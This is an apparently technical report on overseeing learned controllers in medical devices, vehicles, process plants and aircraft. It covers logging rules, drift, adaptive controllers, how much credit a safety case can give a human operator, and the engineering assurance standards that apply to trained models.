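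US rules for automated insulin controllers set a shorter minimum for what must be logged. Innolitics' *Software as a Medical Device, Therapeutic, PCCP, Real-World Evidence, Pediatric* reproduces them along with the FDA's decision on CamAPS FX. A controller must record its commands, the confirmations it receives, malfunctions, alarms, the user's acknowledgements, and any loss of connection. The minimum doesn't include glucose readings or the software version. CamAPS FX records more than the minimum, including every calculation, the user's inputs, the settings and the mode.

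Each entry carries the time from the device that created it, so the interval between entries from different devices can be wrong. If the pump's clock is two minutes behind the phone's, a wearer who acknowledges a pump alarm on the phone after 30 seconds will seem to have taken two and a half minutes.

### How much a device can store

Suppose a robot logs 40 signals, each 4 bytes long, 100 times a second:

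40 × 4 bytes × 100 per second = 16,000 bytes per second (16 kB/s)

That comes to about 1.4 gigabytes a day. A 64-gigabyte card would fill in 46 days, and uploading one day's data at one megabit per second would take about three hours. A rolling buffer, which overwrites its oldest readings with the newest, needs only 480 kB to hold the last 30 seconds.

Other machines produce very different amounts of data. An insulin pump that logs the same 40 signals every five minutes produces 46 kB a day, or 17 MB a year, and can keep all of it. One uncompressed colour camera recording a million pixels at 20 images a second produces 60 MB a second, so even a 30-second buffer takes 1.8 GB. A balancing robot issues 500 commands a second, so a log that runs at 100 Hz captures only one in five.

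### What event-triggered recording misses

Many devices therefore save the buffer only when triggered by an event such as hard braking, a takeover by the monitor or a press of the stop button. Even 100 events a day would fill only 48 megabytes.

Event-triggered recording misses failures that don't set off a trigger. If a car's perception system fails to detect a cyclist and the car passes 20 centimetres away, it doesn't brake, so no recording is saved and the buffer overwrites the data half a minute later. The method also misses ordinary operation and causes that develop slowly, such as deposits that build up in a heater over a week. The robot company's 41 recordings of weak braking, for example, don't show how many wet-weather stops went well. A crash may also cut the power before the device has saved the buffer.

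Some of these gaps can be filled with little storage. Saving a random 30-second clip every hour adds 11.5 megabytes a day, and saving one reading of each signal per minute adds 0.23 megabytes. Together they take up less than 1% of the space a continuous log would need. The clips provide a sample of normal behaviour and the readings show slow trends, but neither is likely to record the cyclist.

### Two draft standards on logging

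Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists three purposes for the logs: to identify risks and major changes, let the provider monitor the product after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. Two standards are meant to supply the details.

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of an international draft, covers logging in general and distinguishes continuous, event-driven, scheduled and conditional logging. Triggers can come from operation (a software error or an outlying input), automated monitoring (drift or an unfamiliar input) or human oversight. Where applicable, the maker must justify its choice of events and the limits on memory and processing power, and specify what the system does when the log memory overflows. According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important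 to log until the system is running.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) ties logging to the AI Act. The logs must allow the provider or an authority to verify that the system matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose, so they must record the model version. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, such as an alarm that fails to sound. This narrows the gap in event-triggered recording but does not close it. If a car fails to detect a cyclist, the system has no expected change to check for, and nothing triggers a record.

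If an identified hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A 30-second buffer alone would not meet this requirement. The provider might have to keep an insulin pump's logs for decades, since high glucose damages eyes and kidneys slowly. Such logs also reveal when a person sleeps and eats, so storing them for long periods puts that person's privacy at risk.

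Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that, as of June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date of its draft. If CEN keeps to that date, makers of controllers for utilities will have six months before Article 12 applies to them.

### Approval for changes that have not happened yet

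In the US, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety, which can include retraining a network. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker have planned changes reviewed in advance and then make them without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their impact.

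For example, a plan for a neural-network insulin controller might allow one retraining a year on data from the same type of sensor. The maker could release the new version only if simulated time with glucose below 70 mg/dL did not rise for 500 test users whose data the engineers had kept out of training.

In the December 2024 version of its guidance, FDA asks makers to limit a predetermined change control plan to a few specific changes that they can test. Makers should specify whether people or software will make each change, and whether it will be the same on every device or differ between patients. FDA suggests setting boundaries for automatic changes in advance. If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", and marketing it is illegal.

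CamAPS FX has a public example of such a plan, which lets the maker add new pumps and glucose sensors if they pass tests that the FDA has already reviewed, including tests of software, cybersecurity and usability. The plan, as Innolitics reproduces it, does not provide for retraining a model.

The EU AI Act allows something similar, because it does not count a change as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the initial conformity assessment.

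### Drift

Even if nobody changes the controller, the process or its sensors may drift from the conditions in the training data. Feedback control can hide this drift, as it did with the deposits in the heater. If a column's thermometer gradually starts to read 0.5 °C too low, the controller keeps the reading on target while the column runs 0.5 °C too hot.

An independent measurement can reveal the error. Suppose a second thermometer normally differs from the first by random amounts with a standard deviation of σ = 1 °C. One comparison cannot reveal a shift of 0.5 °C, but the average of n independent comparisons has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. With 100 comparisons that is 0.1 °C, so the shift is easy to detect.

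Comparing devices helps to find the cause of a shift. A shift in one device suggests a bad sensor, a shift in one production batch suggests a supplier's fault, and a shift in every device on the same day suggests the latest update. The remedy depends on the cause. Retraining may help if the raw material has changed, but if the thermometer has drifted, retraining on its readings would build the error into the network.

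### Controllers that adapt on the device

Some controllers adapt to such changes automatically. The DBLG2 app, for example, uses a self-learning module to adjust how it handles meals, correction doses and background insulin based on the wearer's history. The FDA cleared the app in December 2025 together with a change control plan, but the public documents do not show whether the plan covers the self-learning module.

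A year earlier, Healthcare Dive reported an FDA official as saying that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device. But the agency had cleared CamAPS FX, whose predictive algorithm is also adaptive, six months before the official spoke. The official apparently meant devices whose trained model keeps learning, rather than hand-designed algorithms that adjust a few quantities.

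Adaptation complicates oversight because 10,000 devices can end up with 10,000 different controllers, none exactly like the one the maker tested. The log then has to include each device's current parameters. A controller can also adapt to faulty data. If a wearer lies on the sensor every night and causes falsely low readings, the module may lower its estimate of how much insulin that person needs.

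People can limit both how far and how fast a parameter moves. Suppose a controller initially assumes that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, and may adjust that figure between 30 and 50, by at most 2% a day. A week of misleading data can then lower the figure only to 34.7, and reaching 30 takes at least 15 days. A clinician who reviews the data weekly can intervene before then, but quarterly reviews are too infrequent. The runtime monitor should not adapt along with the controller, or both may learn the same mistake.

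### Updates that make experience out of date

An update can make a controller more reliable but its overseers less effective. In a hypothetical example, the old version of a warehouse robot's software fails in 100 of 10,000 situations. The operators know how it tends to fail and catch 90% of the failures, so they miss ten. The new version fails in only 60 situations, but the old version handled 30 of those well. The operators still catch 90% of the familiar failures but only 20% of the new ones, so they now miss 27.

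| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 100 | 30 |
| New failures | 0 | 30 |
| Failures the operators miss | 10 | 3 + 24 = 27 |

The updated controller fails 40% less often, but operators miss nearly three times as many failures until they learn its new behaviour. A maker that compares only the total failure rates would overlook this. It should also count the situations that the old version handled and the new one does not, and tell operators about them before the update, because a note such as "bug fixes and improvements" would not help a warehouse operator. FDA recommends that a device's labelling describe the changes made under a plan and how users will learn of them, for example through a version history.

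### Too late for the first victim

A review prompted by an injury comes too late to help the injured person. Telling that person that the fleet is now safer does not answer this objection, because they never agreed to be used to find its faults.

Correcting a fault after the first injuries can still prevent many later ones. Suppose 10,000 machines each run ten hours a day, and a hidden fault injures someone once in a million machine-hours. Without a correction, the fault would injure someone every ten days on average, or about 37 people a year. If the maker recognises the pattern after two injuries, takes another 30 days to correct every machine and removes 90% of the risk, about eight people are injured in the first year. Operators who each watch one machine could not find this fault from experience, since a single machine would run for 274 years on average before it injured anyone.

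Data from deployed systems reveal things that trials miss. The maker of CamAPS FX analysed data from 9,869 users over a median of 265 days, roughly 7,000 person-years, whereas the ten trials supporting the application covered fewer than 300 person-years on the system. Some users kept a setting that intensifies insulin delivery switched on for 9 to 13 hours, which nobody had done in the trials. Their time below 70 mg/dL rose from 0% to about 1%, though reports of severe low glucose did not increase. The manual now includes warnings about the setting. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared the app but was still uncertain about rare events and about people unlike the mostly white, well-educated trial participants, so it said it would order a further study of people using the app.

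Reviewers can sometimes find a fault in the logs before it injures anyone. If the fault in the example causes 50 near misses for every injury, the fleet has five near misses a day. If the triggers record near misses as well as collisions, a team that spots the pattern within a week has about an even chance of doing so before anyone is hurt.

Releasing an update in stages also limits how many people a new fault injures, but only if the fault causes injuries often. A fault that injures someone once in 10,000 hours would cause about three injuries on average in a 30-day trial on 100 machines, compared with 300 across the whole fleet. A fault that injures someone once in a million hours would probably not appear in the trial, and the maker would release the update to the whole fleet.

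The objection therefore holds where harm is irreversible and comes without warning. In those cases the runtime monitor and fallback controller have to protect the first person at risk, because review can only improve them afterwards. The objection is also stronger for one-off machines. A single distillation column runs for 8,760 hours a year and would take 114 years to reach a million, so its engineers have to learn from similar plants or from simulation.

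Correcting a whole fleet also requires a fix that works. Waymo's cars entered construction zones again about six months after similar incidents had led to a pause. A company can decide in advance that if a fault recurs after a fix, its machines will stay out of the conditions where it occurred until new tests show that the next fix works.

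## How much credit a safety case can give to a person

A maker that returns machines to service after a fix has to show that they are now safe enough, and it often argues in part that a person will step in if something goes wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The claim is what the maker wants others to accept, such as "this column will not burst". The evidence is test results, calculations and records, and the argument is the explanation of why that evidence supports the claim.

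### What "the operator will prevent it" assumes

Suppose the learned controller on a distillation column can fail by opening the steam valve too far, and the pressure then takes 20 minutes to become dangerous. The safety case claims that the operator will close the valve by hand before then. That claim needs at least nine premises. The last column of the table is a judgement about common practice.

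| Premise | Possible evidence | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure sensor still works when the controller has failed | Deliberate faults | Tested |
| The alarm sounds early enough | Deliberate faults, calculation | Tested |
| An operator is at the console and awake | Rosters, spot checks | Assumed |
| The operator notices this alarm among the others | Unannounced drills | Assumed |
| The operator works out what is wrong | Simulator trials with realistic faults | Sometimes tested |
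| The operator is willing and allowed to lose production | Records of past shutdowns | Assumed |
| The manual valve control works without the controller | Function test | Tested |
| Closing the valve lowers the pressure in time | Calculation, plant trial | Tested |
| All of this will still be true in three years | The same tests, repeated | Assumed |

The operator prevents the hazard only if all eight premises about the emergency itself hold. If each holds in 99% of emergencies, independently of the others, the operator prevents the hazard in 92% of emergencies. If each holds in 98%, the figure is 85%.

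Manufacturers tend to test the equipment but assume that the person will respond as needed. Boeing's simulator trials for the 737 MAX, for example, reproduced the movement of the tail surface but not the alarms that would accompany it. According to the blog post *ADAS Code of Practice* (2018), safety arguments for driver assistance typically end with the driver being responsible for safety. This establishes who should act, but it is not evidence that the driver will manage to do so.

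### Controllability, and how many drivers it takes to show it

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 rates the driver's contribution as "controllability". *Agonising Over ASILS* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018) quotes the standard's definition, an estimate of the probability that the driver or others at risk can gain enough control to avoid the harm. Events in class C0 are controllable in general. At least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm in C1, 90% to 99% in C2, and fewer than 90% in C3.

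The standard combines this rating with the severity of the harm and the exposure to the situation to decide how rigorously the maker must develop the system. Suppose adaptive cruise control cannot slow a car enough on a tight exit ramp, a situation that is uncommon but could kill someone. A C3 rating requires the maker to meet the second-lowest of four integrity levels, while a C1 rating requires only ordinary quality management. If the maker is optimistic about drivers, a potentially fatal hazard can therefore end up with no special safety requirements.

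A test of drivers can support the rating. If a share p of all drivers can cope, the chance that n randomly chosen drivers all cope is pⁿ. A flawless test supports p at 95% confidence if

pⁿ ≤ 0.05

because a population in which only that share can cope would produce such a good result at most one time in 20. For 20 drivers, 0.85²⁰ is 0.039, so 20 successes out of 20 support a controllability of 85% (the exact limit is 86%). For 99%, the result first drops below 0.05 at 299 drivers.

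*How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (Forster, Naujoks and Keinath, 2021) calculates these numbers and also allows for failures.

| Controllability to support | Drivers needed, no failures | Drivers needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Carmakers commonly use the 20-out-of-20 test from an industry code of practice, but it does not reach the 90% at which class C2 begins. A US guideline on driver distraction is weaker still, accepting a display if 21 of 24 people pass. That is 88% of the sample, but it supports a pass rate of only about 71% in the population.

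A maker cannot fix a failed test by adding people. Suppose it tests 19 drivers, sees one failure and recruits 11 more to reach the 30 that the table requires when one driver fails. If the true controllability is exactly 85%, the chance of passing rises from 4.6% to 7.1%, so the test no longer gives 95% confidence. Forster and colleagues advise fixing the sample size and the acceptable number of failures beforehand. They suggest 59 people, because the result still supports 85% if four fail for odd reasons, such as misunderstanding a question.

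Testing 20 drivers 15 times each is no substitute for testing 299 drivers, because the same person's attempts resemble each other and practice improves the later ones. Forster and colleagues regard studies with more than 100 participants as impossible in practice and recommend expert assessment for the higher levels. A C1 rating therefore tends to rest on expert judgement, although no feasible test could show that drivers perform as well as the rating requires.

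### Why test drivers do better than owners

*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, reports a test that BMW researchers ran with 20 drivers on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. A trained safety driver sat on the passenger side, which had extra pedals, and could make the car drift out of its lane while the participant drove hands-free. Each participant experienced one drift with a warning and one without, in about half an hour of assisted driving. All 20 steered back. In the 18 cases with usable video, they reacted within 0.4 to 1.4 seconds.

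However, the safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and the space beside the car was clear. This kept the test safe and the results comparable, but it limits them to attentive drivers. Some participants steered so hard that the safety driver helped steady the car. In interviews afterwards, eight of 18 said that the system, not the driver, had been responsible for driving.

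The test therefore makes drivers look better than they would be in ordinary use. The participants also knew they were being studied, and they met their second fault soon after their first. Twelve of the 20 had never used such assistance before, so they had little time to grow complacent. An owner may meet one fault a year, perhaps while reading a message. In the Boston study of Volvo drivers, one group was distracted for about a third of the time it used the assistance. At that rate, if every attentive driver copes with a fault but only half of the distracted ones do, 83% cope overall, and the hazard belongs in class C3.

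The type of response also matters. Ellims and Monkhouse distinguish practised reflexes from deliberate reactions. When they used a motor in one wheel to pull a test car sideways, drivers generally corrected the steering within half a second, much as they would in a gust of wind. Emergency braking is less predictable, with reaction times from 0.32 seconds to over four seconds. Drivers respond to a lane drift with the kind of correction they make every day, so the Phoenix result is weak evidence of whether they would notice that a car has failed to detect a stationary lorry.

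Some of this uncertainty can only shrink after the car goes on sale. Wolter, Caccia Dominioni and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Vehicle Integration in the Code of Practice for Automated Driving*, want makers to check customers for loss of skill, excessive trust and misuse. Until then, the safety case should at least state the conditions of its test. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a similar rule for automatic fallbacks in driverless vehicles. For a success rate to count as evidence, they require its lower confidence limit, the operating conditions, the time limit, the definition of failure and the sample size. Under this rule, the claim for Phoenix would be "at least 86% of attentive drivers, in light traffic, with room to drift".

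### Credit for answering an alarm

Process plants use layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a fault by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed. Suppose the controller opens the steam valve too far once in ten years, the relief valve fails once in 100 demands and the operator fails once in ten. The column then bursts once in 10,000 years on average.

Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) sets the same conditions for counting a person as a protection layer as for counting a valve. The layer must be independent of the initial fault and of the other layers, so an operator whose mistake started the problem gets no credit for correcting it. It must also be capable of stopping the accident, kept in practice, and validated at the claimed failure rate.

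HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for British inspectors, counts an alarm and the operator's response as a low-integrity safety function if together they reduce the risk by up to a factor of ten. A maker may claim a larger reduction, but the sensor, alarm, operator and valve must then together meet the much stricter standard for safety instrumented systems. The factor applies to the whole chain, so if the equipment fails in 2% of demands and the operator in 10%, the chain fails in 11.8% and falls short of a tenfold reduction.

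*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that company policies ranged from giving the operator no credit to giving a factor of 100. With the same equipment and operator, the estimated burst frequency of the column in the example would be once in 1,000 years under the strictest policy and once in 100,000 years under the most generous.

Logerot (2022) writes in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* that claiming the factor of ten is fairly common, and asks whether companies do enough to ensure that the response really works 90% of the time. By the formula for test drivers, a plant would need 29 successful drills in a row to support 90%, which would take about two and a half years at one unannounced drill a month. A factor of 100 would need 299 drills, or 25 years, and most of the operators would have retired or moved on by then.

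### Estimating human error without a test

Where drills are too few, analysts turn to human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability of an error from the type of task and the working conditions. A well-known method, HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), starts with a basic error probability P₀ and raises it for each unfavourable condition. With two conditions, the formula is

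P = P₀ × [(F₁ − 1)A₁ + 1] × [(F₂ − 1)A₂ + 1]

F is the largest factor by which a condition, such as time pressure, can multiply the error probability. A is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the condition applies.

In a hypothetical case, P₀ is 1%, time pressure can multiply it by up to 11, and poor feedback can multiply it by up to 6. An analyst who sets both values of A at 0.2 gets 1% × 3 × 2 = 6%, which justifies the factor of ten. A colleague who also follows the method correctly but chooses 0.5 and 0.4 gets 1% × 6 × 3 = 18%, which is too high to justify it. HSE warns that such assessments require expert application and are subject to user error, and its guidance does not specify what reliability to assign to an operator.

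The method is more useful for comparing designs than for supplying a figure. Both analysts would agree that removing the time pressure helps, and under the formula it would cut the first estimate to 2% and the second to 3%. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a similarly modest tool, which uses the response time and working conditions to check whether a failure rate of one in ten is plausible and is not meant to justify one in 100.

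### When the monitor and the person fail together

Suppose a runtime monitor fails to stop a dangerous command once in 1,000 demands, and a person fails once in ten. Multiplying the two rates gives the failure rate claimed in the safety case, one in 10,000.

The monitor's figure is easier to test. The same formula requires 2,995 demands without a failure, and software can run that many recorded cases overnight. A single failure raises the total to about 4,700. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) studies how many further successes an assessor needs to regain confidence after one failure, using a method that also accounts for the assessor's prior knowledge.

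The multiplication is harder to justify, because the correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(monitor fails) × P(person fails, given that the monitor has failed)

The person's probability of failing is the same when the monitor fails as it is overall only if the two kinds of failure are independent. Suppose 30% of the monitor's failures come from a faulty sensor that also feeds the person's display, so the person always fails in those cases. If the person fails in 10% of the other cases, they fail in 37% of all cases where the monitor fails.

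A missing alert does more damage. In many designs the monitor also raises the alarm, so when it misses a hazard, nobody gets a warning. The person's failure rate of one in ten probably comes from drills in which the alarm sounded. Without the alarm, the person might fail in 80% of cases.

| Relation between monitor and person | Person fails when the monitor has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
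| Shared sensor behind 30% of monitor failures | 37% | 1 in 2,700 |
| Monitor raises the only alarm | 80% | 1 in 1,250 |

In the last row, the person improves safety by a factor of 1.25 instead of ten. Even if only 11% of the monitor's failures also disable the person, the two fail together twice as often as the safety case claims.

Designers can restore some independence by giving the person a different source of information, such as a second pressure gauge with its own alarm. They should then test people with the monitor switched off and silent, because that is when the safety case relies on them.

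### Checklists or experiments

An auditor has to decide whether to ask for such tests or accept documents. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare the two as ways to check compliance with the EU's legal duty of human oversight. A checklist might cover whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer is adequately trained and has been told about automation bias. It takes little effort to complete, but an arrangement can pass every item and still not work. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time, and testers would count how many errors the overseers detect and correctly override.

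Experiments need specialists and money, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiments, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues worry about small companies in particular. They also warn that without testable standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible.

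They suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. This would miss the worst cases, where the checklist gives a clear but wrong answer. An auditor who asked whether the Phoenix drivers had received instructions could have ticked the box, even though nearly half of the drivers misunderstood who was responsible. It would be better to choose a method for each premise. A document or a quick inspection can show that the manual valve control exists, but only a drill can show that operators notice the alarm.

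The code of practice that Wolter and colleagues describe already works somewhat like this. Its draft has 39 main yes-or-no questions about drivers and their cars, which independent evaluators should ideally answer. Some questions have a pass mark that must be tested by experiment, such as the number of participants who must cope with a takeover. For others, the evaluators rely on published norms or expert opinion.

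### Should the number be zero?

Some companies give operators no numerical credit. They still install the alarm and train people to answer it, but the other layers have to meet the safety target alone.

The best argument for giving the person no credit is that credit lets a maker install a less reliable monitor. Suppose the target is one dangerous failure in 1,000 demands. A maker that credits the person with a tenfold reduction in failures can install a monitor that fails once in 100 demands. If the person in fact fails half the time, the machine fails dangerously once in 200 demands, five times the target rate. Without the credit, the maker would have to install a monitor that fails once in 1,000 demands, and the same person would reduce dangerous failures to one in 2,000. The estimate of the person's reliability is also the figure most likely to be wrong, because it comes from small samples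 of alert people, and operators become less reliable as the controller improves and leaves them less to do.

The opposing argument is that giving a person zero credit is also an estimate, and often a bad one. Accident records, as Ellims and Monkhouse point out, leave out the emergencies that people handled well, so they make people look less capable than they are. Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* attributes some of the reluctance to give credit to prejudice, and notes that the main industry guidelines allow a human response to count as one layer of protection in a scenario. Giving credit also creates obligations, because under the standard that HSE applies, an alarm that counts towards safety needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary one. If the alarm gets no credit, a manager looking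 for savings may cut the drills first.

Zero credit is also unworkable for driver assistance. Suppose a Level 2 car needs the driver to prevent a crash once every 1,000 kilometres. In the IIHS comparison with Waymo, human drivers had a police-reportable crash about every 400,000 kilometres. To match that rate, the driver may fail only once in about 400 interventions. Nobody could sell the car without crediting the driver, but the safety case would then rely on the driver to reduce crashes by a factor of 400, when engineers at a chemical plant would hesitate to claim more than ten for an operator. Drivers have some advantage over operators because they can watch the road continuously and often correct the car by reflex. But to support that figure, a maker would need nearly 1,200 interventions by ordinary owners in everyday driving, without a failure.

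The credit should therefore depend on the task. A factor of ten is defensible for the operator of the column, who has 20 minutes, if the alarm has its own sensor and the plant holds unannounced drills. Someone standing beside a balancing robot that falls in 1.3 seconds should get none. For a Level 2 car, the maker should have to support its figure with recordings from customers' cars, including data on how often drivers were looking away.

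Whatever credit a maker gives the person, it can also calculate the risk without that credit. For the column, the risk then rises from one burst in 10,000 years to one in 1,000. A regulator who sees both figures knows how much of the claimed safety depends on someone answering an alarm, and can ask to see the drill records.

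## Assurance standards for learned controllers

Drill records show how well operators respond to alarms, but makers also need evidence about the model itself, and engineering standards define what counts as such evidence. Most of these standards date from when people wrote every line of control software, and their publishers have only partly adapted them to trained models.

### Why tracing requirements to code no longer works

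Conventional assurance traces each requirement to the code that implements it. Suppose the steam valve on a distillation column must close when the pressure exceeds 8 bar. A programmer writes an instruction that compares the pressure with 8 bar, a reviewer links the instruction to the requirement, and a tester tries 7.9 and 8.1 bar. The reviewer also looks for instructions that serve no requirement, which are suspect, and instructions that no test has run, which need another test.

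A network trained to do the same job contains no such instruction. Its program is a loop that multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. Any threshold it has learned near 8 bar depends on hundreds of weights. A single test runs nearly every line of the loop, so a maker could truthfully report almost complete code coverage after trying one pressure.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that engineers can trace source code to functional requirements but cannot do the same for the low-level design that a machine produces in training. According to the National Academies, the training examples take the place of a written specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the network behaving sensibly on inputs that fall between the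 examples.

Testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. To support a failure rate below one in a billion hours at 95% confidence, a manufacturer needs about 3 billion hours of testing, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Conventional software has the same problem, which is why its assurance relies heavily on tracing and review, but these provide much less support for a trained model.

### The general standards

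IEC 61508 is the basic standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It gives each safety function one of four integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, the lowest level allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest level allows one in 100 million hours. A person can be part of the safety system, for instance by acting on a reading a device displays.

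The 2010 edition hardly deals with AI. It rates artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at the top three levels, but that entry predates today's networks and covers only one narrow use, so it is weak guidance on whether a network may control a valve.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, covers AI used inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and as a tool for designing safety functions. Like other technical reports, it gives engineers information but sets no requirements.

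The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to go further, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* gives the guidance part the same three uses, which do not include human oversight. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute.

### Road vehicles

| Standard | What it covers | People | Edition |
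|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems | Whether drivers can control the hazard | Second, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a function that works as designed but is not good enough | Foreseeable misuse | First, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors and inadequate outputs of AI elements | Not in its official summary | First, 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Products that work without human intervention | Third, 2023 |

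If a car's perception network misses a cyclist at dusk, the cause determines which standard applies. ISO 26262 covers the failure if a faulty memory chip corrupted a weight, while ISO 21448 covers it if nothing is broken but the training data included too few cyclists at dusk. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both kinds of cause within the AI element. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less consensus.

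ISO 21448 also covers drivers more than summaries of it usually suggest, because foreseeable misuse includes overreliance. After the IIHS survey, makers of Level 2 systems could no longer claim that they couldn't foresee owners treating their cars as self-driving.

UL 4600 sets no pass mark for the network, so the quality of a safety case written under the standard depends on who reviews its argument.

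### Aviation: authority and criticality

Aircraft makers have a practical reason to take on the difficulty of certifying machine learning. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) name perception in poor visibility and flight-path prediction as problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in the second issue of a concept paper in March 2024. This approach classifies systems by how much authority the AI has.

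| Level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | The person, with the AI supplying information or suggesting actions |
| 2A and 2B | The AI can act by itself, but the person oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3A | The AI, with a person safeguarding it remotely |
| 3B | The AI, with nobody supervising |

In Baum and Laux's terms, the person is in the loop at Level 1 and mostly on the loop at Level 2. The condition "at any time" is hard to meet in a fast control loop. If a learned controller stabilises an aircraft that would otherwise go out of control within half a second, the pilot may have an override but cannot use it in time if the controller fails. For that failure, the aircraft is in practice at Level 3, whatever level it has been assigned. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recognises that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking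 whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

A second scale, the development assurance level, ranks how much harm a failure could do, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Under the 2024 paper, EASA will initially accept supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D. EASA attributes these limits to a lack of operating experience and of agreed ways to show compliance at the higher levels.

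That limit works only if the hazard rating is accurate. Boeing rated the MCAS hazard "major", which corresponds to level C, because it assumed pilots would respond immediately. A learned version of MCAS with the same rating would have been within the limit. Overestimating how well pilots will respond can therefore result in a model being allowed in a function where it shouldn't be used.

The paper's objectives also require an applicant to assess whether users will lose their skills, to avoid creating overreliance, and to decide when to give users an explanation, based on how urgent the situation is.

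None of this is binding yet. EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025, in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation. Until then, EASA can use the concept paper to set special conditions for individual projects. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. Comments closed on 12 August.

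*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay about the draft, describes a proposal for "delegated oversight", in which an independent system imitates a watchful human. If such a system alerts nobody, it is a runtime monitor and not human oversight, though it may still be valuable. The essay also describes a "net safety benefit" rule, under which a system that demonstrably makes flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic.

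The industry's own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 covers supervised models that stop learning before deployment, up to level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The target publication date was June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December.

The draft excludes human factors and reinforcement learning, both of which matter for oversight. EUROCAE plans a separate report on human factors, and another on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The first issue would therefore not cover a controller trained by reinforcement learning, like the one at ENEOS Materials. A network trained to imitate an existing controller fits the draft better.

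### Medical devices and robots

IEC 60601-1-10 covers medical controllers that measure a physiological variable, such as glucose, and adjust treatment to control it. The Johner Institute explains that makers must specify how the device behaves in normal operation and in the worst case, limit its outputs where necessary, and analyse possible disturbances. The standard also covers logging, alarms and interface usability. Its latest amendment dates from 2020. The EU has not yet harmonised it under the current medical-device regulation, so following it creates no presumption of compliance.

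The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on the same type of device refers to this standard throughout. It recommends fallback modes and stress tests under clinically relevant worst-case conditions. Manufacturers can run some of these tests on simulated patients if they first check how well the simulation predicts real patients' responses. The guidance also notes that users may become overconfident, lose their skills or find the technology overwhelming.

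The guidance gives no recommendations on machine learning. This omission matters little for testing the whole control loop, which works the same way for a neural network as for a PID controller. If a simulated patient's glucose falls to 50 mg/dL, the device fails the test with either controller. But simulated patients vary only in the ways their designers thought of, and a network may fail on a variation they left out. The manufacturer still has to justify the network's training data without help from the guidance.

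ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation in a workplace. Both deal with safe design, protective measures and the information that users need. ISO is also preparing ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance and would fall if a safeguard cut their power.

### Data coverage and robustness

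A learned controller has no trace from requirement to code, so an assessor cannot determine which requirement produced a command. The declared operating limits partly make up for this, because the assessor can check whether the controller was working within them and whether the maker's data covered those conditions.

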